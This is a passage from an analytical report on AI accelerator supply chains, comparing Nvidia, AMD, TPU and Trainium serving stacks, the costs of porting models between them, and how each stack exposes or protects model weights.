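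Tests on models whose weights anyone can download could persuade a supplier that a second stack works, and they don't expose any secret weights. OpenAI ran its published Jalapeño tests on three such models, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5.

OpenAI had already run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on engineering samples in June (OpenAI, 2026). Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited into its labs, describe a demonstration that used the same model. They found that Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some settings in under two weeks. A security team would struggle to review software that changes so quickly, though nothing suggests that a visitor could have copied the weights.

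Cheaper ports would weaken the case for a permanent second stack. Anthropic's AMD work took about three days with Claude's help, and OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to get three models that weren't in its original plan running fast on Jalapeño within two months. If a port costs $10 million instead of $200 million, the ceiling before any porting is $1.01, and a finished port lowers it by only one cent. The developer could then leave the second stack switched off, with no weights on it, and lose almost no bargaining power. It would still need a contract for the chips and time to secure the new stack before using it.

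### The 30 percent estimate

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), also writing for SemiAnalysis, provide the best-known evidence for the bargaining argument. They write in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had "already saved ~30% on their entire lab wide NVIDIA fleet" before deploying any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* retold this as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated by threatening to switch.

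Patel and colleagues, who made the original claim, attribute the 30 percent figure to their own model of total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running the chips) and to OpenAI and Anthropic. They publish no price that OpenAI actually paid. Just before giving the figure, they argue that Nvidia protects its position by investing in AI developers instead of cutting prices. The 30 percent therefore probably counts Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount on the chips.

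Whether an investment is a discount depends on what the investor gets for it. Suppose OpenAI buys $100 of chips and Nvidia buys $30 of new OpenAI shares. OpenAI has spent a net $70 in cash, but it has also given up shares. It has saved $10 if those shares were worth $20, and nothing if they were worth $30. It may also have gained by raising money that other investors would have offered only on worse terms. Since OpenAI's shares had no public market price in 2025, outsiders can't say how much of the 30 percent was a real saving.

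AMD's warrant is much closer to a real discount, because the supplier gives its own shares to the customer. If OpenAI pays almost nothing to exercise it, the whole warrant would be worth $32 billion at an AMD share price of $200, on a deal from which AMD expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue". OpenAI will get the full amount only if it buys all 6 gigawatts and AMD's shares do well. But AMD is a challenger paying to win a customer, which is different from Nvidia charging less.

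It is also unclear whether TPUs caused Nvidia to invest. Patel and colleagues list CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale among the cloud companies Nvidia has backed. These companies have a strong incentive to keep TPUs and AMD GPUs out of their data centres. Nvidia may have invested to keep rivals out, but it may also have wanted to help fast-growing customers buy more of its chips.

A 30 percent saving is plausible given what TPUs offered. Patel and colleagues estimated that an outside customer could rent Google's Ironwood TPU for up to 30 percent less per hour than Nvidia's GB200 and about 41 percent less than its GB300. In a later test, SemiAnalysis measured up to 50 percent better performance per dollar on Ironwood than on Nvidia's B200 and B300. To match that, Nvidia would have to cut the cost of using its chips by a third. The 30 and 50 percent figures are best cases, and neither comparison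 includes Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

### Nvidia's margins since then

Nvidia's reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) rose from 73.4 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2025 to 74.8 percent a year later, while its revenue doubled from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. If Nvidia had cut its prices for everyone, the margin should have fallen. With unchanged costs, a 30 percent cut would have brought it down from 73.4 to 62 percent.

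A private discount for OpenAI would be much harder to see in the margin. If OpenAI accounted for a tenth of Nvidia's sales, a 30 percent discount for it alone would have lowered the margin only to 72.6 percent. Higher prices for other buyers or cheaper production could easily hide that drop. The margins are good evidence against a general price cut, but they don't show what OpenAI paid.

Nvidia expects its margin to dip to 71 to 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026) reports that Huang had already lowered expectations for the following financial year to 72 to 73 percent because of higher costs.

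The main reason is the price of memory chips. TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*, a Chinese news brief, reports that Nvidia blamed memory prices and expected its own price increases to help its margin recover. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) also reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its 2026 pricing. Since Nvidia plans to charge more, it does not seem to be under much pressure from its rivals, though its prices might have gone up even more without TPUs and AMD's GPUs.

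### The limits of leverage in a shortage

Sceptics of the bargaining argument can point out that a developer can move only as much work as the rival supplier has chips for. In the earlier example, suppose the rival has enough chips for only a tenth of the developer's tokens. The $200 million port then adds $2.00 per million tokens instead of $0.20, and the ceiling for that tenth is $3.00. The developer has no alternative for the rest. If other buyers are waiting for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia also loses little by refusing a discount, because it can sell them whatever the developer turns down.

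Rival chips seem to be scarce. Constantin notes that Google's own researchers have had to queue for TPUs because customers have bought so much of the capacity, and that Google expects most of its revenue from TPU sales to come in 2027. In late 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that Google's main constraint was a lack of electrical power, partly because agreeing a contract with a new data-centre company could take up to three years. Shortages also strengthen Nvidia's bargaining position. The same analysis describes cloud companies that must choose between hosting TPUs and securing Nvidia's newest systems.

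Shan and colleagues write that data-centre power, rather than budget, limits OpenAI. When a developer can't get more power, using a cheaper chip that produces 20 percent fewer tokens per megawatt reduces what a site can serve by a fifth. A rival chipmaker then needs to offer more tokens per megawatt, because a lower price alone may not be enough.

Jalapeño looks strong on that measure. OpenAI reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much peak output per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, based on each chip's rated power. Shan and colleagues find that it also beats Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin on tokens per megawatt and roughly matches it on tokens per dollar, partly because Broadcom takes a smaller margin than Nvidia. But OpenAI supplied the numbers. The analysts watched the test runs in person, but the runs covered only single exchanges with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Jalapeño also will not be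 plentiful until late 2027, while Vera Rubin is already shipping.

The sceptics have the better case on price for 2026. OpenAI may have gained investment from its suppliers, but there is little sign that Nvidia's chips became cheaper. That could change in 2027 and 2028 if AMD, Google and Broadcom deliver as planned.

The chip shortage also makes developers less likely to neglect a second stack for now. A developer that is short of chips will keep every stack busy, and engineers tend to look after systems that many customers depend on. Once chips are plentiful, a developer may keep a stack running mainly to strengthen its bargaining position, and would then have much less reason to pay for the stack's security.

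## Nvidia and AMD: two toolchains for similar chips

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and ROCm is AMD's counterpart. Each includes a compiler and a large set of libraries, and a program compiled for one will not run on the other. Nvidia and AMD GPUs are more alike than any other pair of chip families a developer could choose, so supporting both gives a low estimate of the work a second family involves.

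The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026. Anyone can download its weights, so engineers at Nvidia, AMD and elsewhere publish how they run it. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. DeepSeek stores most of the weights in 4 bits each, so the file is only about 865 gigabytes.

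A server with eight Nvidia B200s or eight AMD MI355Xs has room for all of it. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* lists the same memory bandwidth for both chips, but 60 percent more memory and 12 percent higher peak arithmetic throughput for the MI355X. Both vendors now have faster chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's MI455X, but there is far more published data on this older pair.

### From the driver to the serving program

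| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware | Nvidia's own | AMD's own | Nothing |
| Programming platform | CUDA | ROCm | Some source code, after translation |
| Tuned libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others | AITER and others | Almost nothing |
| Kernels for the model | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton, TileLang | Some source code, but little of the tuning |
| Communication between chips | NCCL over NVLink | RCCL over Infinity Fabric | The commands, but not the best way to use them |
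| Serving software | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | Most of vLLM and SGLang |

vLLM and SGLang are open-source serving programs that run on both vendors' chips. The code that queues requests, groups them and returns answers is largely the same on each. In vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a published recipe for running the model, the Nvidia and AMD start commands look very similar. The main addition for AMD is a setting that turns on AITER, AMD's library of tuned kernels. TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's own serving program, and ATOM is AMD's.

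Most of the work is lower in the stack, in the kernels. To save time on long texts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the earlier text and uses only a small part of it for each new token, which requires several new kernels. Doubleword's *Bringing Up DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD MI300X* (2026), a worklog about a smaller model with the same design, explains that when AITER has no kernel for an operation, vLLM falls back on a generic one written in Triton, a language that compiles for both vendors' chips. The generic attention kernel works, but it is several times slower than a tuned one.

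The chips also exchange data differently. Nvidia connects the eight GPUs in a server through a switch, so any two of them can use the full 900 gigabytes per second. According to Zyphra, an AI company that serves models on AMD chips, each AMD MI355X instead has a separate link to each of the other seven, and reaches its peak of 537.6 gigabytes per second only when it uses all seven links. Two MI355Xs exchanging data only with each other get a seventh of that, about 77 gigabytes per second. Code that passes data from neighbour to neighbour therefore runs well on Nvidia and badly on AMD, and Zyphra had to replace one such algorithm with one that uses every link.

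Even in the shared serving software, features can arrive at different times. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* recipe notes that one method of drafting several tokens ahead reached Nvidia chips in version 0.25.0 and AMD chips in 0.26.0. A feature can also stay off after a user turns it on. On the MI355X, one setting is meant to make vLLM combine two steps in a single fast kernel, but vLLM does so only if about half a dozen conditions hold. Otherwise it uses the slower path and records this only in its most detailed log.

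Nvidia's software had problems too. TensorRT-LLM contained a kernel written for models whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's have 7,168, so a check in the code stopped the program with an error. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the kernel. For more than a week, TensorRT-LLM ran the model without crashing but produced corrupted answers.

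### Why the weight files differ

A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, which is very crude for storing a weight. Both vendors use codes that stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, the format divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each, and the chip multiplies every value in a block by its scale.

The vendors use different scales, as a table from AMD shows. MXFP4, an open standard, has one scale for every 32 weights, and it must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, has one for every 16 weights, an 8-bit number that can take values such as 0.75. NVFP4 also has a scale for the whole matrix, which is set to 1 in the example below.

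Suppose four weights come from one block of 16 and four more from the next block. In MXFP4 all eight share a scale.

| Weights | In NVFP4 | In MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 2.25, −1.5, 0.375 | (6, 3, −2, 0.5) × 0.75 | (4, 2, −1.5, 0.5) × 1 |
| 0.375, 0.1875, −0.125, 0.03125 | (6, 3, −2, 0.5) × 0.0625 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) × 1 |

The MXFP4 scale has to be 1, because a scale of 0.5 would limit weights to a maximum of 3. At a scale of 1, 4.5 becomes 4, and three of the four small weights round to 0. This example favors NVFP4, which stores all eight weights exactly. Real weights lose some precision in both formats.

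A chip that reads MXFP4 could not use the NVFP4 file unchanged. The byte that means 0.75 as an NVFP4 scale means 2⁻⁷⁵ as an MXFP4 scale, so every weight in the block would become practically zero. The file would also contain twice as many scales as an MXFP4 file of the same weights.

The MI355X does arithmetic in MXFP4 but not in NVFP4. AMD has added a workaround to vLLM that keeps the weights in NVFP4 and expands them to 16 bits just before each multiplication. The MI355X's peak speed at 16 bits is a quarter of its peak speed at 4 bits, and expanding the weights takes time. AMD recommends this method for checking accuracy rather than for serving users.

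Going from AMD's format to Nvidia's is much easier. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, support both formats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*. Software can also convert MXFP4 to NVFP4 by splitting each block of 32 values in two and giving both halves the original block's scale. A model card on FriendliAI's website reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 297 of 300 maths questions correctly before such a conversion and 296 after.

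A developer could therefore keep a single MXFP4 file for both vendors. DeepSeek used MXFP4 for most of V4-Pro, but developers still ended up with more than one copy. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* recipe uses DeepSeek's file on the older H200 and a separate NVFP4 copy on the B200, so covering both chips takes two complete sets of weights of about 865 gigabytes each. On launch day, AMD's software did not yet support DeepSeek's file on the MI355X, so Shan and colleagues had to use an 8-bit copy, which would take up about 1.6 terabytes.

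Nvidia's and AMD's 8-bit formats have mostly converged. The B200 and MI355X use the same standard, but AMD's older MI300X uses a variant in which each byte represents half the value. For example, the byte 00111000 means 1 on a B200 and 0.5 on an MI300X. Doubleword found that many parts of vLLM did not account for this difference.

The 4-bit formats may converge as well. According to xpu.pub (2026), the MI455X can use MXFP4 codes with blocks of 16 and fractional scales, which brings it closer to Nvidia's approach. If it can also read NVFP4 files directly, a developer that skips the MI355X may never need separate 4-bit weights for AMD.

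### Compiled files that contain weights

vLLM and SGLang normally keep the weights in separate files, and the compiled kernels they save contain none. TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for neural networks, works differently. It produces a file called an engine, which by default includes the weights. Engineers can instead build a stripped engine and supply the weights when they load it.

TensorRT-LLM originally relied on these engines, but newer versions load ordinary weight files by default. Two teams using TensorRT-LLM may therefore need quite different protection for their compiled files. A standard engine also works only on the type of GPU it was built for, so a team with two generations of Nvidia chips may have two engines, each holding a full copy of the weights.

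Compiling more of the model in advance can also make security updates harder. TileRT, an open-source program for Nvidia GPUs, turns the whole token-generation stage into one large kernel. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, engineers have to compile this kernel separately for each model and for specific driver versions. If Nvidia fixes a security flaw in the driver, they probably have to rebuild and retest the kernel before installing the update.

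### How large the gap is

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that it reruns as the software changes. It measures how many tokens per second each GPU produces and how many each user receives. A server that handles more users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly, so a fair comparison of two chips must use the same speed per user.

The table follows DeepSeek-V4-Pro through 2026. The July result comes from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* and the August results come from its *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. AgentX replays real coding sessions with long prompts.

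| Date | Chips and software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | B200 on SGLang, MI355X on AMD's version of SGLang 0.5.12 | B200 produces about 5 times as many tokens per GPU, at 15 to 30 tokens per second per user |
| July | GB300 (72 Nvidia GPUs in one rack), MI355X | GB300 produces 7.4 times as many tokens per GPU at about a quarter of the cost per token, at 47 tokens per second per user |
| Before 21 August | B200 on vLLM, MI355X on SGLang | Equal performance per dollar |
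| After 21 August | The same, with a newer vLLM | B200 ahead |

SemiAnalysis attributed the gap in May to software, because the two chips have such similar specifications, and thought AMD could close it within a couple of weeks. The chips didn't change between May and August, so software explains much of the improvement. But the forecast was too optimistic. In August the MI355X matched the B200 running vLLM but was behind the B200 running SGLang.

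AMD's results still improved very quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers raised the MI355X's output 110-fold in 26 days. That figure overstates the progress, because at the start each user received only 2.4 tokens per second, slower than most people read. At 10 tokens per second per user, output rose nearly 13-fold, from 169 tokens per second per GPU on 2 May, when the 4-bit weights first worked, to 2,162 on 21 May. Nvidia's results improved too. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes a fivefold gain on the GB300 between April and June.

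Results for other models are mixed. Fourteen weeks after the release of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, SemiAnalysis found that the MI355X was up to 40 percent cheaper per token than the B200 for the model's 8-bit version. For the later GLM 5.3, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user, but the MI355X running ATOM beat the GB300 at some other speeds.

ATOM also explains part of the difference between these results and AMD's own claims. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a comparison done in partnership with AMD, puts the MI355X ahead on two of three models, with its largest lead (30 percent) on ATOM. But SemiAnalysis reports that most AI labs don't want to run ATOM in production. MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which vendors submit their own results, is also easy to misread. AMD won the DeepSeek R1 test in September, but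 HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) notes that AMD used 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's largest entry used 288.

These results suggest that the MI355X is worth using, at least for some models and speeds. They also show why installing every update immediately is tempting. At 10 tokens per second per user, the MI355X produced 1,208 tokens per second on 10 May and 2,162 on 21 May. A developer that kept the older build while it reviewed the new one would have had 44 percent less output from the same chips.

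Reviewing it would have taken effort because AMD's improvements were in a separate branch of SGLang, not the main version that most users install. During those weeks, the benchmark team switched to a new software image every two or three days.

### The staff a second GPU family needs

AMD's improvements to DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from 31 sets of code changes, mostly by four engineers. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) thanks 21 AMD engineers by name for their help with its coding benchmark. AMD paid for that work, which benefits any user of the model.

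A developer that keeps its model secret has less outside help. It can write the kernels itself or have AMD's engineers write them, which means revealing much of the model's design to AMD. In either case, most of the work can be done without the real weights.

Testers do need the real weights, because they have to check whether the model still answers as well as before. vLLM's recipe reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the MI355X scored 95.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Scores on two chips could therefore differ by about 1.5 points by chance, so this test would miss a small loss of quality.

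The same recipe includes faster MI355X settings for coding sessions, but warns against using them in production. With these settings, the chips exchange some intermediate results in 4 bits. The model still passes the GSM8K math test, but the vLLM project notes that this does not settle whether the lower precision harms the model's output. A developer needs harder tests, and has to repeat them on both chip families whenever the model, the serving software or the driver changes.

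An operator that adds AMD GPUs also needs on-call engineers who can tell a faulty GPU from a faulty kernel, and security reviewers who understand AMD's driver and firmware. Experience with Nvidia's driver helps only a little. Both vendors publish the source code for the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux operating system but keep most of their firmware closed, so reviewers depend on each vendor to disclose and fix firmware flaws.

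No AI developer has published how many people this takes. A plausible minimum is four kernel authors, two testers, two security reviewers and six on-call engineers, each on duty one week in six. Of these 14 people, the two testers and six on-call engineers would be the most likely to need access to the real weights. A developer could manage with fewer people if its Nvidia engineers learned ROCm, but each of those engineers would then have access to two stacks.

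New chips from the same vendor add to the work. AMD's MI355X processes threads in groups of 64, while the MI455X uses groups of 32, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). Engineers will have to retune many of the kernels they wrote for the MI355X. Nvidia's GPUs also use groups of 32, so some Nvidia kernels may be easier to port to the MI455X than to the MI355X.

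### Kernels written by AI

AI could make much of this staff estimate obsolete. Anthropic's partial port to the MI355X took about three days with Claude's help. In July, AMD and Anthropic started a multiyear project to use Claude to optimise workloads for AMD's GPUs and speed up ROCm's development. All of AMD's customers use ROCm, so OpenAI's weights could sit on machines running code that a competitor's model wrote.

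Controlled tests of AI-written kernels are less encouraging. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested how well models translate code from PyTorch, a popular neural network library, into HIP, the language of ROCm. GPT-5's kernels compiled in 75.5 percent of cases but were correct in only 24.0 percent. When it only had to speed up an existing HIP kernel, 87 percent of its kernels were correct.

GPT-5 is well over a year old, so current models would probably score higher. A far smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reached 34.0 percent on the translation task after training on the project's examples. This suggests that GPT-5 failed partly because it was trained on too little AMD code, which is fairly easy to fix.

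*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tested AI-written Triton kernels in real AI software. On average, 43 percent passed all the correctness tests. Even kernels that passed could make the whole model less accurate or slower, which happened in 25 percent of cases.

The usual tests can also pass incorrect kernels. A typical test runs the new kernel and a trusted one on a few random inputs of a single size and compares the outputs. Suppose a kernel processes numbers in groups of 64 and mishandles an incomplete last group. It would pass a test with 1,024 numbers, which fill exactly 16 groups, but fail one with 1,000, which leave only 40 for the last group.

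Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, built nine kernels with the kinds of mistake that AI models make, along with 15 correct ones. The standard check, which tests only one size, accepts such faults. Comparing each kernel's output with a high-precision reference across many sizes and number formats caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With an expanded set, run on five types of Nvidia GPU, the tests again caught every faulty kernel and passed every correct one. The experiment doesn't measure how often AI models make such mistakes, because Sarkar planted them deliberately. Human engineers make them too, as in the TensorRT-LLM kernel for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

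Better tests will make AI-written kernels more reliable but do little for security. They compare a kernel's output with the right answer, so a kernel can pass while also copying weights into memory that another program sends off the machine. Someone still has to read the code or design the host so that copied weights can't leave it. AMD's team produced 31 sets of changes in 26 days. If AI systems can write that many in an afternoon, reviewers will either delay the work or approve code they haven't properly read.

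## TPU and Trainium: compilers tied to one vendor's chip

On a GPU, serving software can usually accept requests of almost any length and choose suitable kernels at run time. TPUs and Trainium rely much more on a compiler that plans the whole computation in advance for fixed input sizes and a fixed number of chips, so each model needs many more compiled artifacts on these chips.

### How model code becomes a TPU program

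Developers write models for TPUs in PyTorch or in JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing. Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains that JAX first runs the model's code once with placeholders instead of real numbers. Each placeholder has only a shape, such as 8 × 4,096, and a number format. JAX records every operation on the placeholders and translates the record into StableHLO, a standard language for describing them. Google's compiler, XLA, then compiles the StableHLO into an executable for one kind of chip. According to Mandalapu's *Decoding the JAX AI Stack*, the code passes through two more intermediate languages before XLA packs the final instructions into bundles, so that several parts of the chip can work at once.

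PyTorch models on TPUs also go through XLA. vLLM sends every model through JAX on TPUs, even those written in PyTorch. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes newer Google software that translates PyTorch directly into StableHLO. On Nvidia GPUs, vLLM instead uses a PyTorch compiler that produces Triton kernels, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

A TPU needs a separate program for every input size. To limit the number of programs, serving software pads each request to the next size in a short list. vLLM's *TPU Optimization Tips*, a guide from 2025, gives the example of a 300-token request. If the sizes are powers of two, the software pads the request to 512 tokens, and 41 percent of the positions are padding. If the sizes are 64 tokens apart, it pads the request only to 320, but the server has to compile and store more programs. The server's first start can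 take from a few minutes to an hour.

### Trainium, NEFF files and NKI kernels

Amazon's process begins much the same way. In the version of vLLM for Trainium, XLA translates the model into HLO, a close relative of StableHLO, and Amazon's Neuron compiler turns the HLO into a program (AWS's *Compilation* shows each step). A security flaw in the XLA code that TPUs and Trainium share could therefore affect both, though each has its own code for generating the chip's instructions.

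The Neuron compiler outputs a NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format) file. According to AWS's *Work with NEFF Files*, it consists of a 1,024-byte header and an archive. The header records details such as how many processor cores the program needs. The archive contains the instructions, a list of data transfers between memories, and any constants. AWS provides a tool for unpacking the file, so a reviewer can at least see which files are inside.

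Each combination of batch size (the number of requests in a group) and request length needs its own NEFF file. NxD Inference, an Amazon serving library, can choose the lengths automatically. AWS's *NxD Inference Features Configuration Guide* explains that it uses powers of two from 128 up to the model's maximum, with one set for processing prompts and another for generating answers. A model that accepts 131,072 tokens therefore needs 11 NEFF files for prompts and 11 for answers, or 22 for one batch size on one chip generation.

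Engineers can also write kernels by hand in NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface. In *Compile NEFF Executables from NKI Kernels*, jifengwu2k (2026) builds one that multiplies two matrices. It copies a small tile of each matrix from the chip's main memory into a faster memory, multiplies the tiles, adds up the partial results in a separate buffer, and writes the finished tile back. The engineer chooses the tile sizes and the order of the transfers to suit Trainium's memories, so the kernel is of little use on other chips. Pallas is a similar language for TPUs. Kernels in either language handle the real weights, so they need the same security review as GPU kernels, but the reviewers must know a much less common language.

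### What forces a rebuild

Both toolchains cache compiled programs and look them up by a key calculated from all the compiler's inputs. JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* and AWS's *Compilation Cache* list those inputs, which determine most of the entries in the table.

| Change | TPU with JAX | Trainium with vLLM | GPU with ordinary kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A batch or request size not yet compiled | New program | New program | Usually nothing |
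| A different number of chips per copy | New program | New program | Mostly the same kernels, with new weight slices |
| A new chip generation | New program | New program | Recompiled and often retuned kernels |
| A new compiler version | New program | New program | Recompiled kernels |
| Retrained weights in the same design | Nothing, unless the program contains weights | Nothing, unless the program contains weights | Nothing |

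Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation* describes a cache key that includes the version of the weights, so every retrained model must be compiled again, which takes 30 to 60 minutes for large models.

A new chip generation can also require splitting the weights into different slices. In an AWS example, a 70-billion-weight Llama model needs about 148 gigabytes of memory. First-generation Trainium has 16 gigabytes per core and doesn't support splitting a model over 10 or 12 cores, so the model is split over 16 cores. Trainium2 has 24 gigabytes per core in its standard configuration, so 8 cores are enough. A developer that uses both generations this way must protect two complete sets of slices.

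Security updates to the compiler take a lot of work for the same reason. A new version invalidates every program in the cache. Recompiling 22 programs at five minutes each would take less than two hours on one machine, but engineers then have to retest the model's answers and speed.

### Where the programs are stored, and whether they contain weights

A TPU program normally contains no weights. Placeholders represent them during compilation, and the host supplies the real weights when it runs the program. But if the model's code refers to an array directly instead of receiving it as an input, JAX may copy the array into the program. JAX's *Handling of closed-over constants* warns that this is easy to do by accident. A newer method keeps large arrays out of the program, but in April 2026 users still had to turn it on, and it didn't cover programs exported for use elsewhere.

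JAX's developers also added a warning for this mistake. According to JAX's *Warn on excessive captured constants*, the warning appeared by default only above 2 gigabytes, which is also the largest program the cache can hold. A program with 1.5 gigabytes of weights could therefore be cached without a warning. Those weights would be less than 0.1 percent of the two-terabyte example model, but a small model could fit completely.

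Amazon's defaults are riskier because anyone who copies the output folder gets the whole model. AWS's *PyTorch NeuronX Tracing API for Inference* describes a function for first-generation Trainium that puts the weights inside the NEFF file unless an engineer turns this off. NxD Inference saves the weights, already split into slices, along with the compiled model.

The newer vLLM cache for Trainium looks safer. Its key depends on the model's structure but not on the values of the weights, so the cached programs presumably don't contain the weights. If they did, two versions of a model with the same structure would share an entry, and the newer version would run with the old weights. Most of the compiled programs (NEFF files) in AWS's public *NeuronWorkshop2025* repository are about 1.5 megabytes, enough for only 3 million weights at 4 bits each. A build system that flagged unusually large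 programs would catch many that included weights by mistake.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the real weights off the machines that compile programs. To compile a model, JAX needs only the shapes and number formats of the weights. On first-generation Trainium, engineers can compile a model with random weights stored separately, then replace them with the real ones. Amazon's compiler also runs on servers without Trainium chips, so a team that compiles with the real weights may copy them to machines that nobody thinks of as part of the serving fleet.

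Both toolchains also let machines share a cache through a network drive or, for JAX, a Google Cloud storage bucket. This saves a lot of time, but JAX's documentation recommends giving the machines that run the workload write access to the bucket. An attacker who controls one of them could replace a compiled program, and the other machines would then run the attacker's version on the weights. The cache key would not detect the replacement, because it identifies the compiler's input rather than its output.

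It would be safer to let only a build system write to the cache, and to have hosts check the build system's signature on each program. Amazon's software supports this with a setting that makes a host stop with an error if it can't find a precompiled program. A developer with secret weights should also avoid Hugging Face's public cache of NEFF files, even though it saves time, because using it means running a stranger's program on those weights.

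### Closed compilers and fewer outside engineers

Most of XLA's source code is public, but Google distributes the part that generates TPU instructions only in compiled form. Much of Amazon's Neuron compiler is closed too. Developers can inspect the code they give these compilers and, in Neuron's NEFF files, part of the output, but they have to trust Google or Amazon for the steps in between.

Nvidia and AMD also keep much of their firmware closed, so the vendors differ more in how many outsiders work on the software. LMSYS (2026) reports that SGLang has over 1,700 contributors and runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. TPU users run a separate version, SGL-JAX, and a PyTorch-based one is due later in 2026. The project's total contributor count is therefore a poor measure of how many people have read the TPU code.

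Few outsiders can examine the hardware either. Trainium has so far been available only for rent inside Amazon's cloud (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia*). This keeps both researchers and thieves away from the chips, but a hostile government could still rent Trainium under a false name and study its software. Secrecy is therefore a weaker defence against hostile governments, the attackers that matter most.

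### TPUs and Trainium in other companies' data centres

Google's control over where TPUs run is loosening. In October 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer them through its own cloud, with the launch due in 2027. Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*, reports that no rival cloud has offered TPUs before. Smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack already run them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and Anthropic leases some for its dedicated data centres.

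Oracle will replace only some layers of the serving stack. Google still designs the chips, the compiler and the links between TPUs. CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026) reports that Oracle will connect the TPUs to the rest of each data centre through its own network cards, which also keep customers' traffic apart. Programs compiled for the same TPU generation and arrangement of chips should still work, so a developer that already uses TPUs could move to Oracle with fairly little work. But the developer's security team would have to review new network cards, hosts and operators.

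Oracle also plans to host Cerebras chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño. If OpenAI used both there along with TPUs, an attacker inside Oracle might be able to reach OpenAI's weights on three chip families. It isn't clear that OpenAI will rent TPUs from Oracle, but Parekh points to a job advertisement for an engineer to lead work on optimising its frontier models for TPUs.

Amazon will start selling Trainium directly to customers in late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026). It is already testing the chips in data centres that it doesn't operate, and it plans to sell complete systems (EconoTimes, *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout*, 2026). Buyers will control physical access to these machines, and they can't assume that the machines will come with the protections Amazon built for its own cloud. More researchers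 will probably get to examine the hardware, and they may well find flaws. That would be bad for developers at first, but better than leaving the flaws for thieves to find.

### A fault that existed only on TPUs

The compiler fault that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025 affected top-k selection, a step in choosing the next token. A model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Top-k selection keeps the k most likely tokens, and the system then picks one of them at random, weighted by probability.

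Suppose a model is completing "The cat sat on the" and has six options: mat (50 percent), sofa (25), roof (15), moon (6), tax (3) and seven (1). With k = 2, it keeps "mat" and "sofa" and rescales their probabilities to 67 and 33 percent.

A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and finding the top few exactly takes time. A faster, approximate method divides the tokens into groups and chooses only among the most likely token from each group. If the groups are (mat, sofa), (roof, tax) and (moon, seven), the candidates are "mat", "roof" and "moon", and the method picks "mat" and "roof" as the top two. It misses "sofa", the second most likely token, because "sofa" is in the same group as "mat". Such misses rarely matter, and the method always keeps the most likely token because that token wins its group.

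A compiler fault can break that guarantee. If the compiled program skipped "mat", the model would choose between "sofa" and "roof". Either makes a good sentence, so a user would be unlikely to notice the fault until enough slightly worse choices had accumulated.

A hidden bug in XLA's TPU compiler caused errors in the approximate top-k operation. It affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The bug did not affect Nvidia GPUs or Trainium because they use different compilers.

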